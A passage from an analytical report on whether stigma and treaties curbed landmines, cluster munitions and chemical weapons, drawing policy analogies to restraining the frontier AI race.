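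### Did governments give up only what they did not need?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by their power and security, object to this account because anti-personnel mines were cheap, crude weapons that perhaps most governments could easily do without. If so, the campaign took credit for persuading governments to make a small sacrifice.

Price replies that campaigners helped shape how states saw their own security interests, so a low opinion of mines can't be treated as a cause that existed before the campaign. The timing supports him, because mines can't have lost most of their military value between 1994, when every state thought them legal, and the end of 1997. Rutherford similarly argues that realism can explain which states signed but not how a ban got onto the agenda. Realism also doesn't easily explain why some European governments gave up a product their own industries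 made.

However, the reply only partly succeeds. The Cold War ended just before the campaign began, which made a land invasion of western Europe much less likely and probably reduced the need for mines there. The states that stayed out were also mostly those a realist would expect, such as India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, which all had hostile neighbours. Even Rutherford, who co-founded an organization for landmine survivors and is unlikely to underrate the campaign, suggests that such groups succeed especially against weapons of "dubious military utility".

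The campaign probably changed the decisions of governments that saw mines as moderately useful and had never asked whether they were worth the harm. There is much less evidence that it could sway a government that believed its survival depended on them. In terms of the two-developer example, most signatories gained little from keeping mines, so a modest stigma was enough. Governments that expect AI to decide their place in the world believe they would lose far more by holding back.

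### Policing a treaty without inspectors

The first check on members is self-reporting. A new member must report to the UN within 180 days of joining, and then by 30 April every year, on matters such as clearance, stockpile destruction and national laws, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Fulfil Other Treaty Obligations*. Nearly 70% of members reported in 2005, but only half had done so by the end of 2018, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Treaty Transparency Reporting (Article 7)* (2019). When a government doesn't report, other members lose an easy way to notice if it is hiding mines, though a missing report doesn't mean that it is.

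When a member is suspected of a violation, the others usually start by talking to it. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance, a small group of member governments, considers "objectively and informally" whether an allegation is potentially credible, in the words of its *Draft Preliminary Observations* (2023). Members have since also asked the committee to follow up on missing reports, according to its *Preliminary Observations* (2024).

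Sudan's case shows how gentle this procedure is. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance began a dialogue with Sudan in December 2014 about allegations of mine use there. Sudan's government was itself under suspicion, but it set up the board that investigated. The board questioned military commanders, company staff, humanitarian organizations and others, and concluded, perhaps correctly, that nobody had ever used anti-personnel mines in the government-held areas in question.

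A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia has tested the treaty's formal procedure. On 24 July 2025 Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told its ambassador to write to the UN Secretary-General, accusing Cambodia of breaking the treaty and asking Cambodia to clarify. Thailand found the answer "less than satisfactory", according to The Nation (Thailand). In December Thailand asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission, which the ministry's *Summary of the Press Briefing* (2025) described as the first use of that mechanism since the treaty took effect.

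Cambodia was at the time one of the four governments on the compliance committee (Meeting of the States Parties, *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties*, 2025). Thailand argued in its *Right of Reply 2* that a government acting in good faith should welcome a mission. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Cambodia again rejected Thailand's accusations at a meeting of the members and called for the treaty's procedures to be impartial, according to the Cambodian news outlet CEN (2026). The International Campaign to Ban Landmines urges members to consider using the formal procedure against violators and to set more detailed rules for fact-finding.

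Campaigners have also done much of the checking themselves. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2003) says it set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998 as a network to document whether countries were complying. Human Rights Watch led it together with groups from Belgium, Canada, Kenya and Norway. By then, the campaign had turned from winning a treaty to persuading the remaining states to join and making sure members kept their promises (*Landmine Monitor 2023*, 2023). The project, now called Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, draws on researchers, campaigners and organizations around the world, and describes itself as the treaty's de facto monitoring regime. It also covers countries outside the treaty, so governments can't avoid scrutiny by refusing to sign.

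This method catches some violations far better than others. A laid mine is physical evidence that victims, mine-clearance teams or journalists may find. Mines hidden in a depot leave no such evidence, and the Monitor's researchers have no right to search depots. The chance of detection, q in the two-developer example, is therefore fairly high for the use of mines but low for secret stockpiling. Missing a stockpile probably matters less for mines than for a more powerful weapon, because stored mines hurt nobody until someone lays them.

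Such monitoring also depends on campaigners being willing to criticize governments they sympathize with. Human Rights Watch (2024) told a panel on the treaty that there was credible evidence that Ukraine, a member fighting off a Russian invasion, had used anti-personnel mines in and around Izium in 2022. It added that many consider this the gravest violation in the treaty's history.

The informal system shows signs of working. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) judges the destruction of stockpiles largely successful. It credits the treaty's compliance procedures, and the community of officials and campaigners around the treaty, with resolving several problems. Human Rights Watch helps to research and edit the Monitor, so it is partly assessing its own work.

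### How the United States came close to a treaty it had refused

The United States kept citing Korea as its reason for staying out of the treaty, an argument that *Time to Sign the Mine Ban Treaty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects. But by 2014 it had accepted most of the treaty's restrictions. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower traces twenty-five years of American policy and explains this change as rhetorical entrapment, in which critics hold a government to a principle it has publicly endorsed until it has no acceptable way to refuse.

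The first step was a statement of principle in 1994, when President Clinton called at the UN for the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines. This gave critics a standard to apply to his own government. Public pressure rose sharply in the spring of 1996. *Influence and Outcome*, a thesis on how the government made its policy that year, describes how a debate among specialists suddenly became public after American troops had deployed to heavily mined Bosnia. From 1996 only the president could authorize the use of anti-personnel mines.

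Each administration then conceded a little more while still rejecting the treaty. Just Security's *Undermining Norms?* (2021), which Bower co-wrote, describes how George W. Bush's government dismissed a complete ban in 2004 but agreed to phase out long-lasting mines because of the harm they did. In 2009 the Obama administration kept the Bush policy, then promised a fuller review after a public outcry. After that review, it announced in 2014 that the United States would stop developing mines that broke the treaty's rules, would not use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and would destroy any stocks it did not need there. It also promised to look for ways to eventually join the treaty.

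In Bower's account, what officials said about mines changed policy partly by changing what the military bought and trained for. Once officials had admitted that mines caused unacceptable harm, they had to look for alternatives, and the US government has spent more than $2 billion on research into them since the late 1990s. Changes in equipment and doctrine made mines less important to the armed forces, which made the next concession easier. According to CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), the United States has used anti-personnel mines only once since 1991, in Afghanistan, and has made none since 1997.

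Bower uses process-tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of decisions and checking whether each step left the evidence that an explanation predicts. This can establish the order of events, and here officials accepted much of the campaigners' description of the problem before the search for alternatives began. The order matters because pressure could hardly explain the change if the armed forces had lost interest in mines before the campaign started. The case also makes it hard to argue that only legal obligation changes behaviour, since the United States had none under the treaty.

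Process-tracing cannot show how much would have changed without the campaign. The United States fought no war in these years in which it badly needed to hold ground with mines, and its soldiers in Bosnia faced mines that others had laid. Both gave the military its own reasons to care less about keeping the weapon. Officials may also have had motives they did not state publicly. And because the government kept its exemption for Korea, the one place where it insisted that mines were vital, we can learn little from the case about whether entrapment can make a state give up something it thinks it needs.

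The explanation also led to a wrong prediction. Bower had expected the Trump administration to leave the 2014 policy alone because mines had become marginal to the American military, but the administration loosened the policy in 2020.

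## How were reluctant governments and arms makers drawn into the cluster munitions ban?

In November 2006 Britain helped the United States, Russia and China keep a ban on cluster munitions off the agenda, but two years later it signed one. Unlike most governments that gave up landmines, Britain had used the weapon recently, in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, and it wanted to keep the types it considered reliable. This makes Britain a harder test of whether stigma can move a reluctant government. Campaigners also pressured the companies that made cluster munitions, and in 2016 the last American manufacturer announced that it would stop making them.

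### From Lebanon to Oslo

Some of the smaller explosives in a cluster munition, called submunitions, fail to explode when they land, and these "duds" can kill people years later. Governments had discussed the problem for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that requires consensus and had failed to ban landmines. Many hoped for a technical solution, such as a mechanism that makes a submunition destroy itself if it doesn't explode on impact. Britain owned one such submunition, the Israeli-made M85.

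The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah undermined that hope. In its last three days, Israel fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon. Clearance teams then found many M85s that should have destroyed themselves, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history for the UN's disarmament research institute (Borrie, 2009). Borrie adds that even a low failure rate leaves many duds if an army fires enough submunitions. Members of the eventual treaty have destroyed 179 million submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). If armies had fired them all, a 1% failure rate would have left almost 1.8 million duds.

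The convention's members met in Geneva that November to review it. Sweden persuaded 24 other states to join it in calling for a ban on cluster munitions that "pose serious humanitarian hazards". The European Union proposed a weaker text that did not require negotiations. Britain, although an EU member, undercut even that proposal by working out a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The rival text provided only for more discussion, and the conference adopted it.

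Norway had expected something like this. On the second-to-last day its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban outside the convention. The United States said it was "disappointed", and the head of the British delegation later complained to Borrie about having built a coalition in under five days, only "to have the rug pulled from beneath us".

In February 2007, 46 states declared in Oslo that they would complete a treaty by the end of 2008. Negotiations continued in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. By 4 December, the day after the treaty opened for signature, 94 had signed, according to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*.

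### How Britain ran out of reasons to refuse

Petrova examined Britain's reversal in a 2016 article, *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*. In entrapment, which Bower also found in American landmine policy, critics hold a government to a principle it has endorsed. Enticement adds the prospect of praise and a reputation for leadership if the government does what campaigners want. The pressure on Britain built up in stages.

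The organizers began by choosing the participants, the agenda and the deadline. Norway wanted only enough states at the first conference to start the process. It drew its first guest list from the 25 states behind the Swedish declaration, and it ran the process with a few sympathetic governments, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. Nobody had a veto. But Norway also wanted Britain to take part, because Britain's close military ties to the United States would reassure other NATO members. Støre told Borrie that British participation made it harder for others to call the initiative "anti-NATO".

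Britain had its own reason to attend, since staying away would look bad and leave it with no influence over the treaty. Foreign Secretary Margaret Beckett accepted the invitation in January 2007 but wrote that Britain did not want "a parallel track" to the existing convention. She underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink, although Norway had already made clear in its invitation that it was starting such a track.

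Governments then made a public commitment in the Oslo Declaration, which promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Britain could accept this because it believed that its better weapons caused no such harm. In March 2007 it withdrew its older types and kept those it considered reliable, including the M85. But it had agreed to judge the weapons by their harm to civilians, so its case for the M85 depended on its claim about how often the weapon failed to explode. Evidence from Lebanon kept contradicting that claim. Britain's position would have been easier to defend if it had argued only that it needed the weapon, because duds in Lebanon could not have disproved that.

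Campaigners also appealed to governments' concern for their reputations. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the alliance of organizations behind the ban, criticized the British text so strongly in Geneva that the two sides argued about who had the better humanitarian credentials. Britain probably wouldn't have joined that argument if it didn't care about its humanitarian reputation. In February 2008 a press release from the coalition accused nine governments of weakening the draft treaty for the sake of the United States. Campaigners also offered a more attractive role, that of the major military power that made the ban succeed. The British government was also divided. Hilary Benn, the minister for international development, had questioned British policy in a letter to his cabinet colleagues that leaked to *The Times*, so critics could quote a member of the cabinet.

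Britain worried that the treaty would expose its soldiers to prosecution if they fought alongside Americans who used cluster munitions. Near the end of the negotiations, it gained a clause that allows members to take part in joint operations with states outside the treaty, which it could present as its own success. On 28 May 2008, two days before the conference adopted the final text, Prime Minister Gordon Brown told his negotiators to support a ban on all cluster munitions, including those still in British service. The clause weakened the treaty, but it let Britain join as one of the countries that shaped it.

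Other explanations fit the case less well. Britain was still defending the M85 well into the negotiations, which makes it less likely that it accepted a ban because the weapons had become less useful, as realists argue about landmines. Its most powerful ally, the United States, did not push it toward a ban either. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) cites leaked American cables as evidence that the United States played up the problem of joint operations to slow its allies.

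The coalition campaigning for the ban aimed at particular decision-makers and used the press to reach them, so mass protest does not explain the change either. One campaigner described the coalition as "very top-heavy", with its leaders talking mainly to other leaders. Borrie recounts that many British organizations doubted the value of mobilizing crowds after more than a million people marched in London against the Iraq war in February 2003 without stopping it.

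It is harder to tell whether British officials were persuaded or just could no longer defend their position. Borrie puts more weight on learning, and argues that many policymakers changed their minds, sometimes repeatedly, as evidence about reliability and harm accumulated. Both probably happened, since a minister who was already persuaded could use the government's public promises against colleagues who weren't. The difference matters for how long the result lasts, because a government that was never persuaded may look for new arguments when the weapon becomes useful again.

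Critics could treat an AI company or government the same way. If it promises to slow down should its system prove dangerous, they can hold it to that promise once they have evidence of danger. But a promise to be "responsible" is much harder to check than the standard Britain had accepted, which people could test by counting duds in a field.

### Praise and the absence of the great powers

Britain joined the process early but accepted a complete ban late. Shame was probably a weaker motive for the governments that led the way, because few people were criticizing them. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, compares the early stages of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns. She argues that the norm began to cascade earlier in both than existing theories predict, and that states started joining because they wanted to be leaders and campaigners praised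 them for it, rather than because they were copying their peers or campaigners had shamed the laggards.

She also argues that such norms can take off because great powers oppose them, whereas the usual view is that a norm needs great powers' backing or has to overcome their resistance. When the United States, Russia and China refuse to lead, other states can. Norway and Austria, which could hardly hope to lead superpower negotiations on nuclear missiles, could each help write international law on cluster munitions. The coalition encouraged such ambitions in Africa too. In March 2008 it called for a strong African voice in the negotiations, and that September it announced that Africa was continuing to lead the way.

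In Bénabou and Tirole's model, competitors who hold back earn the most honour when few others do, and those who don't hold back face the most shame when most others do. If this is right, a campaign might do well to start by praising those who hold back and later shame those who don't.

However, the states that earned the most praise generally gave up the least. Norway owned cluster munitions, but it faced no war in which it expected to depend on them. States also win praise more easily when their treaty can save lives without the great powers joining. Medium-sized countries that renounced superintelligence might earn the same prestige, but American and Chinese developers would keep racing unless those countries controlled something the developers needed.

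### Making governments argue for exemptions

The Oslo Declaration left open which cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm. Banning only a list of the worst types would have required campaigners to prove that each type belonged on it, and a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by changing the design. The existing laws of war also put the burden of proof on critics. They judge most weapons by how an army uses them in a particular attack, so critics have to show that the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage, which only the attacker may be able to estimate.

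The negotiators defined cluster munitions broadly, banned the whole category, and left governments to argue for whatever they wanted to exclude. Borrie calls this structure "define-and-ban" and argues that it helped states with different views to converge. Campaigners against landmines had already used public questioning to shift the burden of proof. In the cluster munitions talks, the draft treaty itself shifted it, because the ban covered a weapon unless someone made a convincing case for excluding it.

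Some governments wanted to exempt weapons with few submunitions, while others proposed a maximum failure rate. Either standard would have been fairly easy to meet on paper. A failure rate also depends on conditions, so a submunition that works on a firm test range may fail in mud or an orchard. After the war in Lebanon, governments found it hard to defend an exemption based on tests alone.

The exemption that survived is narrow. It covers a weapon only if it meets all of these conditions:

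- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each also has an electronic means of deactivating itself

The treaty also makes clear that it exempts these weapons because they are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the dangers of duds. A government that wanted to exempt another weapon would have to show that it avoided the same harms.

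Governments with cluster munitions were badly prepared to justify them. For years they had rarely needed to explain in detail why the weapons were necessary, and they offered few sustained arguments during the Oslo process. With the definition reversed, a government that said nothing in Dublin would lose its weapons, which it would have kept under the older convention.

The structure bound only governments that had already agreed to some kind of ban, and the United States, Russia and China stayed away. Stigma had to bring governments into negotiations before the definition could influence what they gave up. The structure also needed a category everybody could recognize. People disagreed about which cluster munitions were acceptable, but they could usually tell whether a shell contained smaller explosives. Negotiators on AI might be able to copy this by banning all training above a certain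 amount of computing power and making developers argue for exceptions. The threshold would be a much cruder guide to danger than a count of submunitions, and developers would have a strong case for many exceptions, such as models for medical research.

### Lists of producers and the banks behind them

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but arms makers in other countries may still need foreign investors. In March 2007, more than a year before the treaty existed, Belgium became the first country to ban investment in cluster munitions producers, according to PAX's *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018). PAX, a Dutch peace organization that co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, has urged banks and pension funds since 2009 to drop such companies. Its reports publicly shamed both the producers and the institutions that financed them by listing their names.

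Dozens of financial institutions adopted policies against investing in cluster munitions producers. Governments moved more slowly. PAX counted ten states with laws against such investments in 2016, and ten years later the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) website listed only twelve, out of more than a hundred members. PAX also warned that such laws are "powerless without monitoring".

The most prominent company on the lists was Textron, an American conglomerate whose other products included mowers and specialized vehicles. Its cluster bomb, the CBU-105, scatters 40 small warheads that use sensors to find vehicles. Textron presented the bomb as a "sensor-fuzed weapon", but it contains far too many warheads to qualify for the treaty's exemption. PAX found that 49 financial institutions had investments in Textron worth nearly $12.5 billion between June 2012 and April 2016. That figure covers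 investments in the whole company, and most of the investors were probably interested in its other products.

On 30 August 2016, Textron told American regulators that it would stop making cluster bombs. Textron later made its final delivery, and Orbital ATK, which supplied a key component, stopped too, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. The Cluster Munition Coalition knew of no other American producers at the time.

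### Stigma or falling orders?

Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016) gave "reduced orders" as the reason. It said that sales depended on foreign customers, that each sale needed approval from the American government and Congress, and that the "current political environment" had made approval hard to get. It did not mention investors or the treaty.

Some of the fall in demand had nothing to do with the treaty. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) reports that the United States had not budgeted any money to buy the weapon for itself since 2007. Textron depended instead on exports to India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had joined the ban. With only a handful of customers and no orders at home, Textron might well have stopped making the weapon around 2016 even without the treaty.

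Stigma could still have reduced the foreign orders by making them harder to approve. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, the United States restricted its cluster munition exports to those with a failure rate below 1%. The government said only the CBU-105 met this standard. Then Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch found several that had failed to work properly. In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a shipment of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*, this was the first concrete step the United States had taken to show its unease with the Saudi bombing campaign. Officials could have started with many other weapons, but they chose one that already had a bad reputation.

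In June 2016 the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of banning transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. The Intercept's *Worried About Stigmatizing Cluster Bombs* (2016) reports that the Pentagon opposed the measure because it would "stigmatize cluster munitions", which it considered legitimate. This objection suggests that defence officials thought stigma had practical effects. Less than three months after the vote, Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions.

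The evidence that investors forced Textron's decision is weaker. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes a Barclays analyst who wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could open the company to investors in "most of Europe". PAX took this as a sign that financial pressure had influenced the company. The analyst's comments do show that the stigma put off some foreign investors, but it had done so for years before Textron acted, and the analyst was describing a benefit of the decision after Textron had made it. The blocked shipment fits the timing better.

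Most likely, weak demand left Textron's cluster weapon vulnerable and stigma, acting mainly through export approvals, helped to end it. Textron could also afford to stop, because the rest of the conglomerate carried on. In a later quarter, sales at its defence unit were $388 million, down from $477 million a year earlier, and Inside Defense's *Textron Systems reports lower sales* attributes the fall partly to the end of the weapon. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would lose most of its business if it gave up frontier AI, so investors would have to threaten far more to make it stop.

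Later events suggest that government demand mattered more than the companies' reputations. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada reports that in September 2025 the Pentagon hired an Israeli producer to make them for the United States, and it cites evidence that the United States intends to resume production itself. By then the United States had also sent some of its old stock to Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) lists the United States among 18 states that make the weapons or reserve the right to. None of the 18 belongs to the treaty. Lithuania has left it, but nobody has confirmed that any state produced the weapons while it was a member.

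## Did stigma stop states from building chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or only from using them?

Stigma has done much more to stop states from using chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than from building them. That is a problem for anyone hoping to slow the AI race with stigma, because the race is to build AI.

One reason is that, as with mines, the chance of detection (q in the two-developer example) is higher for use than for development. A laboratory can look the same from outside whether its staff are developing vaccines or weapons. A government also gives up less by renouncing use than by renouncing development, since it can keep the weapon in case a rival strikes first.

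### A ban on gas that left the factories open

Governments banned gas shells before anyone had developed them. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* traces the prohibition to the 1899 Hague conference, where delegates renounced shells that spread asphyxiating gas, largely because they thought the promise had little significance. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but later negotiators could still use the promise to present each new ban as restating an old one. Campaigners against landmines later used this tactic, known as grafting, in much the same way.

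A second ban, at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, also passed because it seemed to require little sacrifice. A subcommittee of experts had recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for an absolute ban instead. The delegates agreed, partly because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

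Luck also helped the stigma against gas. In the 1920s the American and British chemical industries wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down. Their lobbyists wildly exaggerated what new gases could do. The campaign backfired because a frightened public wanted a ban rather than better preparation. AI companies that advertise how powerful and dangerous their systems will become may be helping their critics in the same way.

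Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined the Geneva Protocol but reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first. In practice, this made the protocol a ban on first use. A state that plans to retaliate needs a stockpile, so governments kept making chemical weapons. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, tabun and sarin, in the late 1930s. The United States and the Soviet Union built up large stocks during the Cold War, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. When the two countries had to declare their stocks in the 1990s, Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000.

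### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The Second World War offers the best evidence that the protocol restrained anyone. The main powers all had gas and were willing to burn whole cities, but none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe. That restraint did not extend to China, where Japan used gas, or to the camps, where Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with it.

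Deterrence explains much of the restraint in using chemical weapons during World War II. Each side warned that it would retaliate, and Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence mattered but argue that it is not a sufficient explanation. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into tunnels and caves in the Pacific, although it would have been extremely effective there and, by their account, Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. They find the same restraint without such a threat in the Korean War and in France's wars in Indochina and Algeria.

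They also ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which leaders were willing to risk. They argue that years of condemnation had set gas apart, so that using it required a momentous political decision. On this view, the taboo helped make deterrence work.

Their example of Vietnam as a war without chemical weapons is doubtful, because American forces used large amounts of tear gas there. The American government maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas.

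Legro gives more weight to military culture, the beliefs officers share about how to fight. His earlier book, *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), compares gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Germany soon abandoned the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning, though they were at least as clear as the rules on gas. Legro thinks the two cases differed because submarines suited the war the German navy wanted to fight, while gas did not suit the fast-moving war the army wanted. He notes that when war began, Germany did not have many of its latest agents in a form it could deliver. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials then gave it more reasons to neglect gas.

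The accounts can be reconciled. Historians generally agree that armies were unprepared for gas warfare, and stigma may help explain why. If officers neglected gas in the 1930s partly because it was illegal and disreputable, stigma had its main effect years before the war, by keeping gas out of training and plans. This is the closest that stigma came to restraining development before 1993. It slowed preparation but did not stop research, as the discovery of nerve agents shows.

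Ordinary soldiers do not seem to have found chemical weapons unthinkable. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* draws on a declassified survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii in 1944, when Japan had already used such weapons. Up to 91% of the men supported using them against Japan, with 24% of the whole sample in favor of using them first and 67% only in retaliation. Most accepted the distinction governments had written into their reservations. But if about a quarter of the men favored first use, restraint must have depended heavily on political leaders. President Roosevelt had publicly ruled out first use in 1943.

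### Iraq and the cost of breaking the taboo

Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931 but still built a chemical arsenal with equipment and ingredients from foreign companies. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, it attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents. In March 1988 it also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people. UN investigators repeatedly confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, but many governments wanted Iran to lose and did little to punish Iraq.

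Stigma did affect how Iraq defended its use of chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald point out that Iraq admitted using them only in the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against them but had a right to defend its territory. In the First World War, Germany had openly argued that gas was no crueller than guns and howitzers, and during the debate over the Geneva Protocol an American senator had called it more humane than shrapnel. Iraq did not make that kind of argument in the 1980s, even though it was using gas.

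This is reasonable evidence that the norm had grown stronger, but the norm did little to help the people of Halabja. Everyone could find out what Iraq had done, so q was high. The loss of standing, k, was small because the governments best able to impose it had other priorities. Critics of a reckless AI developer could face the same problem if the developer's government were a valued ally.

Price and Tannenwald also describe how the taboo's link to "civilized" conduct weakened it outside Europe. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the idea himself in 1988, telling critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." A norm tied to being "civilized" may do little to restrain states that others regard as uncivilized.

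### What the inspectors found and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the ban from use to production and possession. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Roper welcomed this on Britain's behalf in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. No earlier measure against chemical weapons had achieved nearly as much.

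The inspectors mattered because the superpowers probably would not have destroyed their main stocks on each other's word. The end of the Cold War also helped. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of what they had. By then they had less reason to expect a war in which they might want the weapons.

Syria shows how much a government can still hide. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some weapons. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors have identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only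 seven by March 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, and more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme.

The investigation sped up considerably after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited 20 locations, and the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that it and the Syrian authorities had found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in what Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls the first such effort since 2014.

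Inspection can be difficult even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe to visit, and they asked the authorities to leave everything in place. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that they had reportedly been destroyed in a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

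Scholars disagreed early on about what Syria meant for the taboo. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the Ghouta attack was strengthening it, because both sides in the war denied using chemical weapons and much of the world was outraged. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* points to weaknesses in the response. The threatened strikes never came, the Security Council did not agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta, and most of those responsible seemed unlikely to face prosecution soon.

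Later events fit the more pessimistic view better. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the convention. In January 2026 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. A government that denies such attacks knows others will condemn them, but it may continue them anyway. Still, destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals probably limited what Syria could do. Many of its later attacks used chlorine, an industrial chemical that is far less deadly than sarin.

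### Poisonings in small doses and tear gas in the trenches

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017, and OPCW inspectors confirmed it. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived another Novichok poisoning.

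Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from his remains contained epibatidine, a toxin originally from a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that anyone who uses a toxic chemical to kill or harm people is using a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

An inspection system designed to count tonnes is likely to miss the small amount of poison an assassin needs. The equivalent problem in AI may be more serious, because a developer might need only a single copy of a trained model, whereas the small amount of nerve agent a laboratory can hide won't win a war.

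In Ukraine the problem is more about proving who used chemical weapons than about finding hidden ones. The agent is mostly CS, a tear gas that police forces may lawfully own but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Western intelligence agencies found that Russian troops were using such gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 incidents since 2022. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) adds that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of them.

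The OPCW has confirmed CS in samples from the front, but outside Syria it can identify perpetrators only if its members grant it that power case by case. The UK government disagrees, and its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* urges the organization to assign blame under its existing mandates. Ukraine therefore ran its own investigation, with the OPCW's help, into a drone attack on a trench in September 2024. It sent its report to all 193 members in November 2026. According to Meduza, the report is the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military.

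Officials from 34 countries and the European Union responded by calling on Russia to stop. Russia's envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using illegal munitions. Neither government openly defends the practice, so the norm still affects what they say. But its effect on conduct looks weak, since Ukraine's count was just over 10,000 when Britain made its statement.

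Tear gas is a hard case because people find it only borderline shameful and armies can say that their own police use it. But there are other hard cases. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*, somebody has used chemical weapons in almost every decade since their invention. Stigma has made them rare in war and inspections have removed the large stockpiles, but governments have still been able to use small amounts of gas and lie about it.

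### The secret Soviet biological programme

Biological weapons are the clearest test of whether stigma works without inspections, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned building them but gave nobody the right to inspect. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, only partly for moral reasons. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and its officials worried that perfecting cheap biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries copy them.

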